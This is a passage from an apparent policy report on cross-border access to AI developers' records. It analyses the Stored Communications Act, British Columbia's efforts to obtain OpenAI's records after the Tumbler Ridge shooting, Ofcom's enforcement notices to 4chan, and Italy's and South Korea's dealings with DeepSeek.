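Requests to OpenAI for content almost doubled between the two periods, and requests for other data nearly tripled. OpenAI disclosed data in response to about five of every six content requests in late 2025, but only one of ten emergency requests, which suggests that describing a case as urgent does little to help an investigator obtain data. Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts. Its report does not list the countries that made the requests, so readers can't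 tell from it how foreign investigators fare.

Anthropic encourages agencies to ask the customer for data first. American courts have taken a similar approach in civil cases. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal court held that the SCA barred a pager company from answering a civil subpoena for text messages but did not excuse the city, which could authorize their release. OpenAI (2026) also warns litigants that it may object to a request for an opponent's data if they have not first tried to get it from the opponent. A foreign regulator could likewise use its power over a local business to get logs from it, but this helps less when the account belongs to a suspect in hiding or to someone who has died.

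### The definitions in the US–UK agreement

The US–UK agreement mostly avoids the question of who is a party to a chat. In the text published by the U.S. Department of Justice, a "Covered Provider" is a private company to the extent that it gives the public "the ability to communicate, or to process or store computer data". A chatbot developer very likely does at least one of these. The definition also includes a company that stores or processes such data on the developer's behalf, so British police could in principle serve an order on the cloud company that hosts the developer's logs.

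"Covered Data" is narrower than everything in the developer's files. The company must hold the data "in its capacity as a Covered Provider", and the data must fall into one of four groups:

- the content of a communication
- "computer data stored or processed for a user"
- metadata about a communication, or about storing or processing data for a user
- subscriber information, if the order also seeks one of the other types

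Conversations, API traffic and action traces easily fit the definition. Staff discussions and model change records do not, because the developer keeps them to run its own business. Whether safety flags fit is uncertain. The developer runs the filter mainly for its own purposes, so a flag is arguably not data processed for a user. But the words "for a user" do not limit metadata about a communication, and a flag attached to one conversation could count as such metadata. British police could reasonably argue that an order for a suspect's chats can include the flags on his account, but they have no similar argument for the developer's records of how often the filter failed across all accounts.

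Another article of the agreement preserves any duty a company already has under the requesting country's law. A British regulator with its own power to demand documents can therefore order a developer to produce its change records without using the agreement or meeting its requirement of a serious crime.

### What follows from either answer

If the SCA does not apply to chatbots, the developer could give a regulator in Seoul a user's entire conversation without violating it, though the developer's privacy promises and other countries' data protection laws might still restrict disclosure. § 2713, the CLOUD Act's rule on data stored abroad, would not cover the developer because it applies only to ECS and RCS providers. The US preservation power would not cover the developer either, which is a serious loss because many logs expire within 30 days. The treaty would still work, because an American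 judge could issue an ordinary search warrant or an order for documents. An executive agreement would have no SCA barrier to remove.

If the SCA applies, the developer cannot legally give the Korean regulator the conversation without the user's consent or another exception. The preservation power would be available, but only if the US government was willing to make the request. The developer could still choose to hand over its staff discussions and change records.

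A cautious company will probably act as though the SCA applies until a higher court says otherwise, because users can sue a provider in the United States for unlawful disclosure, while refusing a foreign regulator with no local leverage carries little risk. Pell and Salgado want Congress to require a warrant whenever the government compels a company to disclose content, and to define "processing services" in modern terms. These changes would probably settle whether prompts are protected, but they would not help a foreign regulator get a developer's internal records.

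The answer matters much less to someone looking for the cause of an accident than to someone prosecuting a user. In the table below, the second column assumes that the SCA covers the developer, and the third uses the definitions in the US–UK agreement.

| Record | Does the SCA bar disclosure to a foreign authority? | Can an executive agreement reach it? | Is it useful for finding the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
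| Chatbot conversation | Yes, without an exception such as consent | Yes, for a specific non-American account in a serious criminal case | Partly: it shows what happened, but often not why |
| Business customer's API traffic | Yes, but the business can consent | Yes, within the same limits | Yes, especially for comparing failures |
| Agent's action trace | Probably, though websites and banks may hold copies they can release | Yes, within the same limits | Yes: it shows the order of events and where the agent went wrong |
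| Safety flag | Probably not for a bare score; probably yes if it describes the user's words | Perhaps, as metadata about a conversation | Partly: it shows whether the developer had a warning |
| Staff discussion | No, except for quoted user content | No | Yes, for failures of judgment or organization |
| Model change record | No | No | Yes, often the most useful when the model itself is at fault |

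## British Columbia's attempts to obtain OpenAI's records after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, and five schoolchildren and an educational assistant at the secondary school. The Government of British Columbia counted another 27 people wounded. Within two weeks, Canadians learned that she had used ChatGPT and that OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier. The police, federal ministers, the chief coroner, the provincial privacy commissioner and the provincial government have since sought information from OpenAI.

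### Two accounts and two kinds of record

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's account, and employees reviewed it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had banned the account for breaking its usage policy. OpenAI did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold for doing so. The shooter then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public.

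*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province's lawsuit gives a different account of the review, alleging that the reviewers recommended telling the police and OpenAI's leadership refused. No court has tested the allegation, and the conversations can't show whether it is true, because they contain only the shooter's messages and ChatGPT's replies. To find out why nobody called the police, an investigator would need the reviewers' notes, the staff's messages and the referral policy that applied in June 2025.

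### The police

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices most of British Columbia, learned of the accounts because OpenAI came forward. A police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that the company had made contact after the shooting. The dates come from police applications to the court, which a group of news organizations got unsealed in August. CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026) reports this sequence:

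- On February 15 the FBI told the RCMP that OpenAI had located two accounts it believed were the shooter's.
- On February 20 the police read in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had reviewed and banned one of them in June 2025.
- On March 3 Constable Jonathan Paquin spoke to an OpenAI lawyer about how the company keeps users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers.
- On March 6 Paquin applied for a production order. A judge signed it that day and gave OpenAI 14 days to comply.

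The reports don't explain why the tip came through the FBI. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act (SCA) may not cover foreign police, so the FBI may have seemed the safer contact.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosure saved the police time, because a Canadian order has to identify the accounts it covers. OpenAI could make the disclosure because the shooter's name was in the news and the company could search for her among its users. After an incident such as an unexplained power failure, a developer might have no name to search for.

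The order demanded each account holder's name, date of birth, telephone number, email address and billing information, according to CJDC-TV's *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026). It also made a second demand for each account, but the court has redacted it. Paquin's questions about prompts and answers suggest it was for the conversations. Both demands covered limited periods ending in February 2026, one of which ended on the day of the shooting.

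A British Columbia judge can issue a production order to a company with no office in the province. In 2018 the province's Court of Appeal allowed one against Craigslist, an American classified advertising site that did business there only online. But Canada has no CLOUD Act executive agreement with the United States. If the US Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI could therefore answer an order with names and billing details but not with the conversations, and the shooter, who had died, could not consent to their release.

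A treaty request for the conversations would have been very strong, because the crime was murder, the accounts were known, and OpenAI had said they contained relevant information. An American judge would have had little trouble finding probable cause. Neither CFJC Today nor CJDC-TV mentions such a request, and neither reports whether OpenAI complied with the Canadian order by the March 20 deadline.

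They do not mention a preservation order either. Canadian police can require a company to preserve data for 21 days on their own authority, or for 90 days with a judge's approval. Routine deletion was less of a risk than usual here because OpenAI had found the accounts itself and knew the police were interested in them. The police had also seized the shooter's phones and laptops, which may have held some of the conversations.

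The visible part of the order covers only the shooter's accounts and would not have produced the reviewers' notes. Paquin told the judge that, to the best of his knowledge, OpenAI was not under investigation for the offense named in his application. The RCMP would need some reason to suspect an offense by the company or its staff before it could ask for internal records on that basis. In July, the RCMP said it had not ruled out charges, but it did not name anyone who might face them.

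### Federal ministers and the chief coroner

Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on February 24. The summons was political and had no legal force, but The Logic reports that ministers were prepared to legislate through two planned bills on privacy and online harms if OpenAI did not change its practices.

According to Lethbridge News Now, Solomon said that the meeting had not covered the details of the shooting because the police were still investigating, and that OpenAI had offered no "substantial new safety measures". Two days later O'Leary sent her letter, which gave the company's explanation for the June 2025 decision. She added that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for reporting accounts to the police, and that it would report the banned account under the new criteria.

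In her letter, O'Leary made a useful admission to the ministers within 16 days of the shooting, but she gave them no records they could use to check it. OpenAI also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, which O'Leary described as being for cases that OpenAI itself had decided to refer. It would not help a detective asking about a conversation the company had overlooked or judged harmless.

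Chief Coroner Jatinder Baidwan ordered an inquest in March. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that it will examine the role of AI, the source of the weapons, and mental health care in rural areas. The inquest resembles an air accident investigation more closely than the other Canadian proceedings do. A jury of five to seven people will hear witnesses in public and recommend ways to prevent similar deaths, but it cannot find anyone legally responsible.

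Baidwan said he had no authority to compel OpenAI, an American company, to take part in the inquest, according to Particle.news' brief news summary, *B.C. Orders Coroner’s Inquest Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting*. OpenAI could still send witnesses voluntarily. The RCMP has promised to participate fully, so the jury may see whatever the police have obtained. That evidence would probably reveal more about the shooter's conversations than about OpenAI's decision about them.

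Baidwan could also apply to a federal court in California under Section 1782, the US law on obtaining evidence for foreign tribunals, but his case would be weak because an inquest does not decide legal disputes.

### The privacy commissioner's order

The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia (OIPC BC) is the public body in this case whose work is most like an AI regulator's. It is independent of the provincial government and enforces the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), which governs how private organizations handle personal information. PIPA allows it to order a person or company to produce documents for an investigation, even if no crime is suspected.

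After news reports linked ChatGPT to the shooting, British Columbia's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC BC) asked OpenAI about its policies, its practices and its applications' interactions with the shooter. *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (La Presse Canadienne, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not provide the information, that the office opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to comply in September, and that OpenAI then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia for judicial review. In a judicial review, a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. The office announced the challenge on October 27, according to OIPC BC's *Newsroom*.

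The investigation concerns the personal information ChatGPT draws on when it answers, such as details from online content or from exchanges with other users. The office wants to know whether that use was appropriate in the circumstances, including whether the answers may influence behavior. Answering this privacy question would require much of the evidence a safety investigator would want. The request for policies and practices also goes beyond the part of the police order that is public.

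La Presse Canadienne does not give OpenAI's grounds for challenging the order, and the company did not immediately respond to its request for comment. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes a dispute over "certain documents", so OpenAI may not be contesting everything in the order.

OpenAI could argue that the commissioner has strayed from privacy into product safety, since privacy offices don't usually examine whether a chatbot's answers encouraged violence. But OpenAI has cited users' privacy when explaining how it decides whether to call the police, and PIPA lets an organization disclose personal information without consent in compelling circumstances that affect someone's health or safety. The commissioner can fairly say that he needs the referral policy to see how OpenAI weighed users' privacy against safety.

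OpenAI might also cite the US Stored Communications Act to withhold the conversations. Even if the judge accepted that argument, the commissioner could still get OpenAI's policies, which bear most directly on why the company stayed silent.

### How far Canadian law reaches

OpenAI would have difficulty arguing in a British Columbia court that PIPA does not apply to an American company. Eight days after the shooting, the province's Court of Appeal rejected that argument from Clearview AI, an American company that copied photographs of people's faces from the internet for a facial recognition service.

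The commissioner had forbidden Clearview to offer the service using images it had collected from people in British Columbia without their consent. When he asked during his inquiries about steps Clearview had agreed to take for residents of Illinois, where it had been sued, the company replied without explanation that it could not do the same for people in British Columbia. The Court of Appeal held that the company's online activities had a "real and substantial connection" to the province, according to Mondaq's *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. The court also upheld the commissioner's order as enforceable.

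OpenAI's connection to the province looks stronger than Clearview's. Clearview had collected pictures of British Columbians who had never dealt with it, while OpenAI gave the shooter an account and exchanged messages with her. But Clearview was contesting an order to change what it did with people's data, and OpenAI is contesting a demand for documents during an investigation. A judge could accept that PIPA applies to OpenAI and still find the demand too broad.

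Canadian regulators had already investigated OpenAI without settling how much they could compel the company to disclose. In 2023, the federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia opened a joint investigation into ChatGPT. Each office acted under its own privacy law, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada explains. British Columbia used the same act it is using now. The four offices published their findings on May 6, 2026. MLT Aikins' *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI’s ChatGPT* identifies the investigated company as OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which Paquin's application also names.

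OpenAI cooperated with that investigation to a fair degree. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* lists the evidence as extensive written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers, interviews with its employees, the federal office's own tests of ChatGPT, and public sources such as published research. Much of this was OpenAI's description of its own practices and what anyone could learn by using ChatGPT. That was enough for a general inquiry into how the company gathered training data, but an inquiry into one user's conversations and one decision by the company's managers depends far more on original records.

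The joint investigation also took almost three years, and it covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were long out of date when the findings appeared. It may also have made OpenAI warier of handing documents to OIPC BC, which already considers the company's main product unlawful. The office concluded that OpenAI would not comply with PIPA even if it carried out every recommendation, because the act is "fundamentally incompatible" with how large language models work. The commissioner has asked the province to reform the act.

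Even if the commissioner wins in court, he may struggle to enforce the order. PIPA's maximum fine for an organization is 100,000 Canadian dollars, which is trivial for OpenAI. Defying a court order would be more serious, because the company could be held in contempt. But American courts generally do not enforce another country's fines or regulatory orders, so the effect would depend on what OpenAI has, or wants to keep, in Canada.

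OpenAI could ask the federal court for Northern California for protection from a Canadian demand for documents, as Google did in an earlier dispute over search results. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a British Columbia order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. The California court blocked enforcement of the order in the United States, but it remained valid in Canada. A demand for documents, however, would raise fewer free speech problems than an order to remove search results.

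### The province sues in California

The provincial government also asked OpenAI for the shooter's chat history. Attorney General Niki Sharma disclosed on September 21 that the company had refused. "We should all be asking them why," she said.

One reasonable answer to Sharma's complaint is that the Stored Communications Act (SCA), if it covers ChatGPT, prohibited OpenAI from disclosing the chat history. The province had also said in July that it was preparing to sue, and few companies voluntarily give evidence to someone who plans to sue them. The complaint would be stronger if it concerned OpenAI's internal records, which the SCA does not protect, but Weichel reports only a request for the chat history.

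Sharma announced the refusal together with a lawsuit against OpenAI in the federal court in San Francisco. *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* (Urquhart, 2026) reported on April 29 that victims' families had already sued OpenAI there. Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more suits at the start of September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the new suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

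In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, including internal messages, and the judge can punish a party that refuses. A lawsuit therefore gives the province a power over OpenAI that none of the Canadian bodies has. The province does not have to show probable cause, suspect a crime or get the Justice Department's help. It can ask for the reviewers' notes and the referral policy as well as the chats.

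OpenAI wants the court to send the cases to Canada. In September it argued that the victims, the police, the school officials, the mental health workers and much of the evidence about what caused the shooting are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California court's summons. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) quotes the company's view that Canadian interests outweigh California's interest in lawsuits against companies that "happen to be headquartered in the state". OpenAI also pointed out that the suits would overlap with Canada's examination of its institutions.

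The argument has some force, because the province claims that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting. To judge that, a jury would need to know what the RCMP would have done after the call, and the witnesses to that are in British Columbia. But OpenAI decided not to make the call in the United States, as Sharma said when reporters asked why the province was suing there. The people who made that decision, and most of the records of it, are presumably there too.

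Moving the litigation to Canada would not necessarily put those records out of reach. American judges often grant such a request only if the company agrees to accept the foreign court's authority, and they can also require it to produce its documents there. Like any other defendant in British Columbia, OpenAI would have to disclose relevant documents or risk losing the case. California courts generally enforce foreign judgments for damages but not foreign fines, so disobeying a British Columbia court in a damages suit could cost OpenAI far more than disobeying the privacy commissioner.

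OpenAI is telling an American judge that the matter belongs in British Columbia while contesting a British Columbia regulator's demand for records. These positions are awkward together but consistent. The company can accept that a provincial court should hear damages claims and still believe that the commissioner has exceeded his powers, a complaint it has taken to a provincial court.

Lawsuits are still a poor substitute for a regulator's power to obtain records. Someone must have suffered a loss that the law recognizes, which rules out near misses. A case can also settle before the documents are disclosed. Courts commonly restrict what a party may do with the other side's confidential documents, so the province might be unable to pass OpenAI's internal messages to the commissioner or the coroner.

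### The ruling of December 3

By the autumn, logs of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations were part of the court record in California, and OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the judge to keep them secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, The Canadian Press reported two days later. American courts presume that the public may see their records, and Corley found that the defendants had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed this presumption. She called a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate because the press had already published much of the material. The magazine Mother Jones had described some of the conversations in September and November, the second time citing unnamed sources.

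OpenAI relied on three grounds, and Corley rejected each of them:

- **British Columbia privacy law.** She described the company's reference to it as vague, and noted that no person or body from the province had claimed a privacy interest while the request was pending.
- **The police investigation.** Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal the logs, and the province opposed sealing.
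- **The SCA.** OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

Corley ordered the release of the documents on December 8. The conversations about making explosives and other weapons will stay out of the public record for now, as the plaintiffs had requested, and the two sides must meet within 14 days to agree on a narrow proposal for filing them under seal. Corley rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, reasoning that ChatGPT's answers to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems were central to the case.

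OpenAI could have made a stronger privacy argument. The shooter could not assert her own privacy, and other people she mentioned to ChatGPT may not know that they appear in the logs, so their silence is weak evidence that nobody objects. The police argument also had some basis. When Paquin asked the Canadian court to seal his applications, he warned that early disclosure could affect the investigation and encourage copycat attacks. But he was writing about the police's evidence, and the RCMP could have raised the same concern in California.

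Corley ruled only on whether the public may read documents that were already in the case. She did not order OpenAI to produce anything to the privacy commissioner, the coroner or the police. She found that the company had failed to prove that the SCA covers ChatGPT, but she did not decide that the law excludes chatbots, and another judge who hears a fuller argument could reach a different result. OpenAI could also ask an appeals court to stop the release before December 8.

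If the release goes ahead, the commissioner and the coroner, along with the public, will be able to read most of the logs. They will still have no reliable way to get the policies and internal discussions that explain what OpenAI did with its warning.

### What each route produced, and when

By December 5, there was no public report of any Canadian regulator receiving records from OpenAI about the shooting. Lawyers for the families and the province had evidently seen the chat logs, since the plaintiffs proposed specific redactions. The table counts the days from February 10.

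| Date in 2026 | Days | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 15 | 5 | OpenAI's voluntary disclosure, passed on by the FBI | The RCMP learns of two accounts |
| February 26 | 16 | Federal ministers' summons | Ministers receive a letter of explanation, but no records |
| March 6 | 24 | Police production order | OpenAI has until March 20 (day 38) to send account records to the RCMP; no report says whether it did |
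| March | 19–49 | Coroner's inquest | No records reported; the chief coroner reportedly cannot compel OpenAI |
| September | 203–232 | Press reporting | Mother Jones publishes details of some conversations |
| September 21 | 223 | Province's request for the chat history | The province announces that OpenAI has refused, and that it is suing |
| October 27 | 259 | Privacy commissioner's production order of September | The commissioner announces OpenAI's court challenge; no records reported |
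| December 3 | 296 | Ruling in the California lawsuits | The public is to receive most of the chat logs on December 8 (day 301) |

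## Regulators that ordered a foreign company directly: Ofcom and 4chan, Italy and DeepSeek

British Columbia's privacy commissioner used his own statute, not a treaty, to order OpenAI to produce documents. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has also sent demands directly to 4chan, an American message board whose users post anonymously. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, has done the same with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Neither company had an office in the regulator's country.

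### Ofcom's two notices to 4chan

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media sites and search engines to protect British users from illegal content, and children from pornography. Section 100 lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for this work from anyone who appears to have it, including documents held abroad. Ofcom does not have to suspect a crime or ask a judge, but the demand must be proportionate.

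One of the notices to 4chan, Ofcom's *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information under Section 100* (2025), requires the company to hand over commercially sensitive material, ask other companies in its group for what they hold, and check its contractors' files. The company may withhold legally privileged material. An AI regulator with the same power could ask for staff discussions and model change records.

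The Act applies to a foreign site that has "links with the United Kingdom", such as a significant number of British users. 4chan told advertisers that 7% of its more than 20 million monthly visitors were British, while an outside estimate put the number at 265,000 to 360,000 a month. Ofcom's *Provisional Decision* (2025) concluded that hundreds of thousands of British visitors were enough. The leading AI developers would easily pass that test, although the Act was written for social media and search and does not cover every chatbot.

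On April 14, 2025, Ofcom emailed 4chan a notice to request its written assessment of the risks from illegal content. In June it sent another to ask about 4chan's revenue, which it needed to calculate a fine. British law treats an emailed notice as served after 48 hours. When 4chan did not reply, Ofcom wrote to the Delaware firm that receives legal papers for 4chan. The firm confirmed that it had passed the message on, but 4chan still did not reply.

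The penalties below come from Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), a case page the regulator has kept up to date.

| Date | Breach | Fixed penalty | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 13, 2025 | Ignoring the two information notices | £20,000 | £100, for up to 60 days |
| March 19, 2026 | No effective age checks for pornography | £450,000 | Up to £500 from April 3 to June 1 |
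| March 19, 2026 | No adequate risk assessment | £50,000 | Up to £200 over the same period |
| March 19, 2026 | Terms of service that did not explain how the site protects users | £20,000 | Up to £100 over the same period |

Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply dated April 17, confirms that the daily penalties for ignoring the notices reached their £6,000 cap. This brought 4chan's total fine for not responding to £26,000 on paper, far less than the £450,000 for having no age checks. The law allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But Ofcom could not find reliable figures for 4chan's revenue, so it set the penalty without considering what the company could afford.

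When Ofcom later renewed its demand for the £520,000 it imposed in March, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

### The lawsuit in Washington

On August 27, 2025, 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington, D.C. They argued that enforcing the Act against American companies was unconstitutional, according to Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025). They asked the court to declare Ofcom's demands unenforceable under US law and to permanently bar Ofcom from enforcing the Act in the United States.

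Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on September 15, 2026. US law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits, with an exception for commercial activity (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). Contreras found that the exception didn't apply because Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses don't ordinarily do. He wrote that the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

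The ruling lets Ofcom go on sending notices, but it does not help Ofcom collect money. Contreras did not decide whether the demands violated the First Amendment or whether an American court would enforce the fines. 4chan's lawyer quotes his comments on both questions in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026). The forums say they have nothing outside the United States, so Ofcom would probably have to collect the fines there. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they do not have to enforce foreign penalties.

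These remarks do not bind other judges. The point about penalties matters more for AI incidents, because a fine for withholding evaluation results would still be a foreign penalty, even though it would raise fewer free speech problems than a fine over what users may read.

### Whether a regulator must use a treaty

4chan also argued that Ofcom's emails had no legal force because Ofcom had not used the mutual legal assistance treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States. By February 26, 2026, Ofcom had sent 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses, none of them under the treaty, according to its April 6 reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

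The argument has some support in American law. In *FTC v. Compagnie de Saint-Gobain-Pont-à-Mousson* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Federal Trade Commission had exceeded its authority by mailing a subpoena to a French company in Paris. The court distinguished a letter that informs someone of a case from one that orders them to produce documents under threat of punishment, because the second exercises state power on foreign soil. Ofcom's notices threatened fines and prosecution, so by that reasoning they needed American consent. But the court was interpreting the Commission's statute, and Congress soon gave the Commission express power to serve such demands abroad, so the United States can't easily object in principle when Britain does the same.

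Ofcom relies on its own statute, in which Parliament allowed it to serve notices by email and demand documents held abroad. The statute's safety duties apply only to how a service operates in the UK and affects its users there. Ofcom answered the free speech argument by saying that the First Amendment binds the American government, not a British regulator. Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act* reports that Ofcom mocked the idea in the Washington court that the "American Revolution prevents the UK from regulating U.S.-based internet services".

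Ofcom has the better argument about whether it may ask 4chan directly. A request for a routine risk assessment falls outside the treaty because it involves no criminal investigation. If regulators could write to foreign companies only through the treaty, most could not write to them at all. 4chan's argument is stronger on enforcement, because a regulator does need an American law or treaty that lets an American court compel an answer. Judge Contreras dismissed the case on immunity grounds without settling the question.

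Congress may change the law. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces Byrne's account of two bills pending in October 2026: the GRANITE Act, before both houses as H.R. 10174 and S. 5478, and the HOMEFRONT Act, before the House as H.R. 10309. Byrne, who campaigns for the GRANITE Act, says either bill would remove immunity from "foreign censors" and let the Americans they target sue them in federal court.

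The final wording would determine whether a demand for an AI developer's logs counted as censorship. The Justice Department refused to help the French with X, so a regulator investigating a chatbot's answers would have reason to worry.

### Companies with something to lose

Byrne claims that only four of roughly 200 American platforms, all four his clients, refused Ofcom's demands. He is partisan, and his count doesn't show how many of the others answered fully. But if it is roughly right, open defiance is rare.

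Larger companies have challenged Ofcom in British courts instead. In February 2026 Ofcom ordered Meta, TikTok and X to say how many posts they had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. X called this the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and said complying would cost millions of pounds. On October 30 the High Court in London rejected the companies' argument that the notices were disproportionate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026).

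OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices and paying customers in Britain, so they are much more like Meta than 4chan. They would probably fight over how much to produce and how soon. Such a dispute could outlast the logs, since about eight months passed between Ofcom's notices and the judgment, and ordinary API logs last about 30 days. A notice gives some protection in the meantime, because destroying information to keep it from Ofcom is an offense with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, but the notice can't recover what the company deleted before it arrived.

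Ofcom's record against smaller foreign companies is poor. Tsai quotes a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines issued under the Act since March 2025. Four of the non-paying sites had blocked British visitors, and three were running unchanged. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, there would be a point at which "we won't be able to recover that money".

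### Italy's questions to DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On January 28 the Garante sent questions to the two companies behind it, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, and gave them 20 days to answer. It asked what personal data they collected, from what sources and for what purpose, whether they stored it in China, and what they had used to train the model. If they had copied personal data from websites, it also asked how they had informed the people concerned.

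DeepSeek replied almost immediately that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. This answer was weak because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free, and people in Italy could download DeepSeek's app from Italian app stores. On January 30 the Garante called the reply completely insufficient, ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data at once, and opened an investigation.

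The order came two days after the questions, far quicker than any treaty request, but it did not fully stop people in Italy from using DeepSeek. It was addressed to DeepSeek and did not tell Italian internet providers to block anything. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order, apparently because DeepSeek withdrew it. People who had already installed it could still use it, and the website still worked, at least at first.

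Italians could also use DeepSeek's R1 model without using the company's own service or sending anything to Hangzhou. DeepSeek had published the model's weights under a license that let anyone run it, and Microsoft began offering R1 on its Azure cloud on January 29.

The outcome of the Garante's investigation is unclear. DeepSeek did later cooperate with Italy's competition authority, which opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after the company made binding commitments to improve the warnings. This cooperation is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's claim that it did not operate in Italy. The commitments changed what users saw but did not require DeepSeek to answer the Garante's questions about training data.

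South Korea's privacy regulator obtained more cooperation from DeepSeek than Italy's did. In February 2025, on the regulator's advice, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea. It also admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and named a local representative. The regulator combined its own technical tests with DeepSeek's explanations, and in April it announced that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts without their consent to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek had stopped the transfers by then, and downloads resumed on April 28. The most likely reason for the difference is that DeepSeek wanted to return to the Korean app stores, whereas it told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy.

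### What gives an order force

A regulator whose orders have no effect in a company's home country can pressure the company in four main ways. How well they work depends on what the company sells in the regulator's country and whether others can run its model.

| Means | Developer whose service local businesses use | Open-weight model that others host |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Strong if the developer has local assets or income | Weak against a developer with no local business; strong against a local host |
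| Removal from app stores | Stops new consumers from installing the app, but leaves the website and the API | Removes the developer's own app, but no other copies |
| Blocking | Stops most use, at a high cost to the country's own economy | Requires a separate block for each host, and can't reach a copy on a user's own machine |
| Personal liability of managers | Strong for managers who live in the country or need to travel there | Strong for a local host's managers; weak for the developer's |

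Whether a regulator can collect a fine from a foreign company depends on whether the company has money or income that local courts can reach. An American developer with no British bank account may still have paying customers in Britain. A court can generally order someone who owes money to a debtor to pay the creditor instead, so a London bank that subscribes to the developer's AI service might have to send its fees to the regulator. This may not work against 4chan, which says it has no operations outside the United States, or against a developer that gives its model away and may have no local income to seize.

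A regulator can put pressure on Apple and Google over their app stores, because both companies have a great deal to lose in most countries. But a hospital or an electricity company typically reaches a model through an API or a cloud service, which the app stores do not control.

Blocking is the strongest measure and the most awkward. In serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make payment and advertising companies stop serving it. Byrne writes that 4chan has already accepted that risk, and that users could get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. Blocking Claude or ChatGPT would harm many British businesses, whereas few would suffer from the loss of 4chan.

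In March 2023 Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. It returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy notices, a way to object to training, and an age check. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, halved for two working days and then recovered. A later version of their work found a more mixed effect, with less experienced programmers producing more. Businesses rely on AI much more now, so a month without a leading model would probably cost them more than it did in 2023.

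A developer can see this too, and may doubt that a regulator would cut off the country's banks. Smaller steps are more believable. The government could exclude the developer from public contracts, or the regulator could stop it from taking new customers until it answers, if the law allowed that.

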